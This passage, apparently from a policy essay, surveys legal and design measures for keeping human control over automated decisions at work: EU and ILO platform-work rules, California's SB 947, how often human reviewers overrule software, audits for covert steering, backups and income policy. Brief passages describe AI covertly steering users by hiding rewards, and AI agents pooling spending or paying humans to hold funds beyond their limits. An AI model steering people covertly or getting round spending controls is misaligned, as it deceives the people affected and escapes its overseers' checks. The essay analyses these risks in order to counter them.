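| Human decisions | Human review, jobs reserved for people | 2 (AI can replace people), 3 (leverage shifts) |
| Knowledge of the rule | Disclosure, audits | 3 |
| Alternatives | Portable ratings, competing providers, human-run backups | 3, 6 (no way back) |
| Resources | Limits on AI spending, shared ownership, guaranteed income | 3, 5 (losses reinforce each other) |
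| Early warning | Measures of human influence | 5, 6 |

Competition, the fourth premise, threatens all of them, so most proposals are for laws that bind every firm.

### Laws that require a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, bans most fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking this and other rules. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. In Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first.

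The authority says Uber has stopped the violations, so the law seems to have had some effect. But the case covers incidents from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has appealed. Some drivers have therefore waited eight years without a final ruling.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further for the about 43 million people in the EU who work through apps. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss them, as Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) explain in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The directive also presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise.

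Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, although about ten others had finished consultations or published plans (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Unions warn that some countries intend to weaken their existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*).

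Platforms might also avoid some of their duties by hiring through other firms, so that a rider's legal employer is a subcontractor while the app still directs her work. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, call subcontracting a structural problem in German food delivery. They support a proposal from the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, to require platforms to employ their riders directly.

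The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, will cover ordinary employers too. It classes software that hires, evaluates or dismisses workers as high-risk, and requires developers to design it so that a person can oversee, overrule and stop it. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), one reason for the delay was that standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards for high-risk systems. They published the first of these standards in October 2026.

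On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, adopted its first treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, according to Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*. The website Bot Populi reports that the US and New Zealand governments voted against it and that 14 others abstained, including those of India, Japan and the UK.

The International Labour Organization's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) lets workers ask for a written explanation of decisions that seriously harm their access to work, and for a review if a platform blocks their account or withholds money it owes them. Platforms must ensure "appropriate human involvement", which the treaty doesn't define. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and it comes into force a year after the second ratification, so it can't take effect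 before mid-2027.

The treaty doesn't protect warehouse workers, even if their employers use the same software as a delivery app. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* points out that the case for urgent action on platforms doesn't show that the risks are limited to them.

### California's second attempt

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have regulated the use of AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. He objected that it imposed duties on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive.

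Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. It bars employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). If they rely primarily on software, a human must corroborate the decision using other relevant information. The version legislators were considering in August had a start date of 1 July 2027, according to Allwork.Space.

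Because of the word "primarily", an employer could say that the software's score was only one factor among several, and a worker would need to know how the decision was made to prove otherwise. The law deals with discipline and dismissal, so software might still be able to cut a worker's shifts until she left. Colorado legislators also considered a bill to stop employers from using surveillance data to set individual wages, but it did not pass in 2025.

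Other new Californian laws keep people in particular jobs. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) lists one that stops California State University from replacing its faculty with AI and another that requires public school employees to be human. These laws work directly against the second premise by making it illegal to replace people even where AI could do the work. They could fail if parents and students come to prefer AI-run alternatives outside the public system.

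The politics behind these laws fits the first premise, that institutions serve people with leverage. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions had told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and that they won on seven.

### How often reviewers overrule software

Human review helps only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the AI. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third of whom said an algorithm had deactivated their accounts at least once. Platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers. So mistakes seem to have been common, but the survey doesn't show whether human reviewers found them or how many went unnoticed.

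Some people who review a computer program's decisions almost never overrule them. From 2014 a program in Poland sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to figures highlighted by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Some clerks had too little time, or feared what their managers would say. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used a program to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of the process.

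Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program scores calls about possible child abuse or neglect. For a while, a fault gave some calls the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. These staff had information of their own, from the caller and from the family's records.

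The differences between these cases matter more when designing a law than whether it mentions a human. A reviewer who sees only the software's score has no basis for rejecting it. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the American health provider Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that her hoarse voice has made her struggle with software that scores her empathy. A reviewer who listened to her calls could take her voice into account.

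A low rate of disagreement between reviewers and the software doesn't prove that the reviewing is bad, though, because the software may make few mistakes. Suppose two companies each block 10,000 accounts. At the first, 500 of the blocks are mistakes, but reviewers properly check only a tenth of cases and catch 50. At the second, 50 are mistakes, and reviewers check every case and catch them all. Both companies overrule the software in 0.5 per cent of cases, but the first leaves 450 people wrongly blocked.

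### Knowing the rule

Workers who know a rule can plan around it and challenge the company for breaking it. Under the Platform Work Directive, platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them and make decisions about them. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing those systems and give workers a private channel to communicate in. The channel may be as useful as the disclosure, because workers who compare their pay can notice patterns that none could see alone. It also helps them organise, which companies' automated systems can penalise. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo because its system had given riders less access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike.

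A disclosure can be accurate but too vague to be useful. For example, "Your pay may depend on how many trips you accept" is true whether declining a trip costs a driver 1p or £5. The ILO treaty requires clear information about a worker's pay and deductions, but it also directs countries to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. A company could argue that this includes its pay formula.

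Companies have a good reason to keep some rules secret. If customers learn that nobody checks refund claims under £20, some will start claiming £19. That reason is much weaker for pay, since an employer who offers a bonus for late shifts wants workers to know about it and respond.

Disclosure also won't reveal steering that a company hides or hasn't noticed, which is why George and colleagues propose auditing records of what users do. Their audit would flag people whose choices have drifted outside the normal range. Suppose that a service has a million users and is steering 10,000 of them. The audit catches 80 per cent of those people, but also flags 5 per cent of everyone else:

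| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Not steered | 990,000 | 49,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 57,500 |

The audit is much better at showing that something is wrong with the service than at finding victims, because only about one in seven of the people it flags has been steered. Without steering, it should flag about 50,000 people, and an excess of 7,500 is far too large to be chance. However, the auditor has to know what is normal and can only learn it from people whom nobody was steering, who may be hard to find if every large service steers its users.

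An auditor who could also see when rewards were available could use a simpler test. The program that Dezfouli and colleagues trained hid rewards by placing them on options that players were unlikely to choose at the time. The auditor could therefore estimate whether a person was less likely to choose an option when it carried a reward than she was in general. If a courier goes to the north of the city 35 per cent of the time, but only 20 per cent of the time when bonuses are available there, someone may be hiding them from her. The gap could also arise innocently, because companies offer bonuses where couriers are scarce. But a company that wanted to attract couriers would announce the bonus, so the auditor should also check whether the courier knew about it.

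### Somewhere else to go

In Emerson's terms, people gain power when they can get what they need elsewhere. The Platform Work Directive gives workers a right to take data about their work, including ratings and reviews, to another platform. A similar right for sellers could help the lamp maker who earns £40,000 a year through a marketplace and could replace only a quarter of that income elsewhere. If taking her reviews with her raised the share she could replace to half, refusing the marketplace's terms would cost her £20,000 a year instead of £30,000.

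Portable ratings could also make things worse. A driver with an unfair rating on one app can now start again on another. If every app asks for her old ratings, the apps may treat a refusal as a bad sign, and one company's mistake will follow her to the others. The ten separate paymasters would then act more like one. A right to move data helps most if workers can also correct the data and companies can't insist on seeing it.

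Competition between providers has a similar limit, because workers gain little from it if every provider builds its software on the same model. EU law gives social media users a different kind of alternative by requiring the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling them. But an alternative has to be easy to keep using. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to stop its apps from returning users to the personalised feed after they had chosen the other one.

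A human-run backup would make the sixth premise, that people can't go back, less likely to hold. In the earlier example, the benefits ministry had 200 caseworkers left after ten years and needed 2,000 to work without its software. If each caseworker could train three newcomers a year, the ministry would have 800 after one year and 3,200 after two, more than it needed. With no caseworkers left, it would have nobody to train newcomers. The remaining staff need real cases to stay in practice, so the ministry could give them a random sample of claims. Comparing their decisions with the software's would also reveal mistakes.

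The backup costs money. If it costs £40 for a person to process an insurance claim and £2 for software to do it, an insurer that handles 10 per cent of its claims by hand spends an average of £5.80 per claim. At 2 per cent, the average is £2.76, which may be cheap enough for a regulator to require of every insurer. Without such a requirement, the backup is an obvious thing to cut because nobody needs it in most years.

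### Limits on what AI can own

Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, which would make it harder for an AI to build up reward power of its own. In most countries an AI can't legally own anything, and in 2024 Utah passed a law against recognising AI as a legal person. But Luna, an AI, ran Andon Market using a company card and owned no money itself. A ban on ownership would therefore do little to limit the control AI systems actually have over money.

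A spending limit addresses the problem more directly, provided it applies to the whole operation rather than to each agent. If a thousand agents can each spend $100,000 and they cooperate, they control $100 million together, and their individual limits do very little to restrict them. Regulators would also have to know which agents work together. Even then, an AI could persuade or pay a human to hold money for it, and that money would be legally indistinguishable from any other human's.

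### Shared ownership and guaranteed income

If labour's share of income falls, people could keep more of their influence by owning the capital that replaces them. In the earlier example of a 100-person economy where ten people owned all the capital, the combined income of the other 90 fell from 54 to 4.5 when labour's income fell from 60 to 5. To bring the 90 back to 54, a public fund that paid its income equally to all 100 people would have to own about 58 per cent of the capital.

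Owning that much would not be enough to put people in charge of the companies, because a fund with shares in thousands of them would probably use AI to decide how to vote those shares. People would still have formal authority over the economy through the fund, but its AI would have much of the real authority.

A guaranteed income is simpler, but it can either reduce people's dependence or increase it. Suppose a woman could replace half of her wage if she fell out with her employer. Here is what she would have each month in three situations:

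| | Wage of £2,000 | Wage of £2,000 and guaranteed £1,200 | Wage of £200 and guaranteed £1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | £2,000 | £3,200 | £1,400 |
| Left if she refuses her employer's terms | £1,000 | £2,200 | £1,300 |
| Left if the state stops paying | – | £2,000 | £200 |

While her wage is £2,000, the payment makes her freer, because she can stand up to her employer and could still survive if the state cut her off. Once automation has reduced her wage to £200, her employer has little hold over her, but the state could leave her almost destitute by stopping the same payment. A guaranteed income therefore increases people's independence most while they still have other income. If a country waits until wages have collapsed to introduce one, people will depend on the state for nearly all their income.

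Alaska has made a small payment of this kind since 1982, when it began giving residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker, faced with a budget deficit, vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and each person received $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the veto was legal, so residents had no right to the full dividend even after more than 30 years of regular payments. But Alaskans could still vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised to pay larger dividends.

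A constitutional guarantee would make a payment harder to cut or attach conditions to, but only while officials obey the courts. Splitting the payment between several funds would help if the funds were independent. If one legislature could change the rules for all of them, recipients would still depend on that legislature.

### Do these rules slow down useful systems?

Businesses object to many of these rules because of their cost. Xinhua reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 over compliance costs and possible penalties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes only provided more time. Waiting for human review can also hurt the public. If software identifies a dangerous driver at 2 a.m., blocking the account immediately protects passengers better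 than waiting for someone to read the file.

Human review is worthwhile when it costs less than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose investigating a blocked account properly takes half an hour and costs £10, and a wrongly blocked driver loses £500. Review is then worthwhile if it prevents more than one wrongful block in every 50 cases. If mistakes are anywhere near as common as the Texas survey suggests, a competent reviewer would prevent far more than that. For urgent cases, a company could keep a reviewer on call at night, as hospitals do with doctors.

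The objection is much stronger for small decisions. If a platform makes ten million job offers a day, one person would need about a century of working time to spend a minute on each of a single day's offers. For decisions like these, people need to be able to see and challenge the rule that produces them instead of each decision. For benefits, a government could let software approve claims by itself but require a person to decide every refusal. If the software approved 90 per cent of a million claims, the ministry's 200 remaining caseworkers could decide the rest. Most people would get their money as quickly as before, though the caseworkers might still defer to the software's advice.

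The postponement of the AI Act's rules is some evidence for the fourth premise. Raposo notes that the language surrounding the amendment included "protecting Europe's competitiveness", so competition may have helped delay safeguards for workers. But the EU didn't abandon the rules.

### Measuring how much influence people have

Gradual losses of control are easy to miss, so Kulveit and colleagues also suggest better measurements, such as tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. That would show how much work AI does, but a society could use a great deal of AI and still control it. A more direct measure of control is how often people correct the software when it is wrong.

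A benefits agency could measure this with a yearly test. A panel with no access to the software's recommendations takes a random sample of 1,000 refusals and decides each claim from scratch. It then checks how many of the wrong refusals the agency had already reversed within a month, whether through its own reviewers or an appeal:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the sample | 1,000 | 1,000 |
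| Wrong refusals | 50 | 60 |
| Wrong refusals the agency had reversed | 20 | 12 |
| Share corrected | 40% | 20% |

The software has become only slightly worse, but people now correct half as large a share of its mistakes as before. If the true share hadn't changed, a difference this large would appear by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. The test would take two caseworkers a year, at 500 claims each, and would give the agency a reason to look for the cause, such as reviewers with too many cases or appeals that take too long.

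A panel that applies the official rule can't discover that the rule is bad. In the Dutch childcare scandal, such a panel would have agreed with many of the ruinous repayment demands, because they followed the rule. A government should therefore also record how long it takes to drop a rule after courts or tribunals start to reject it. For Robodebt, the government took at least two and a half years.
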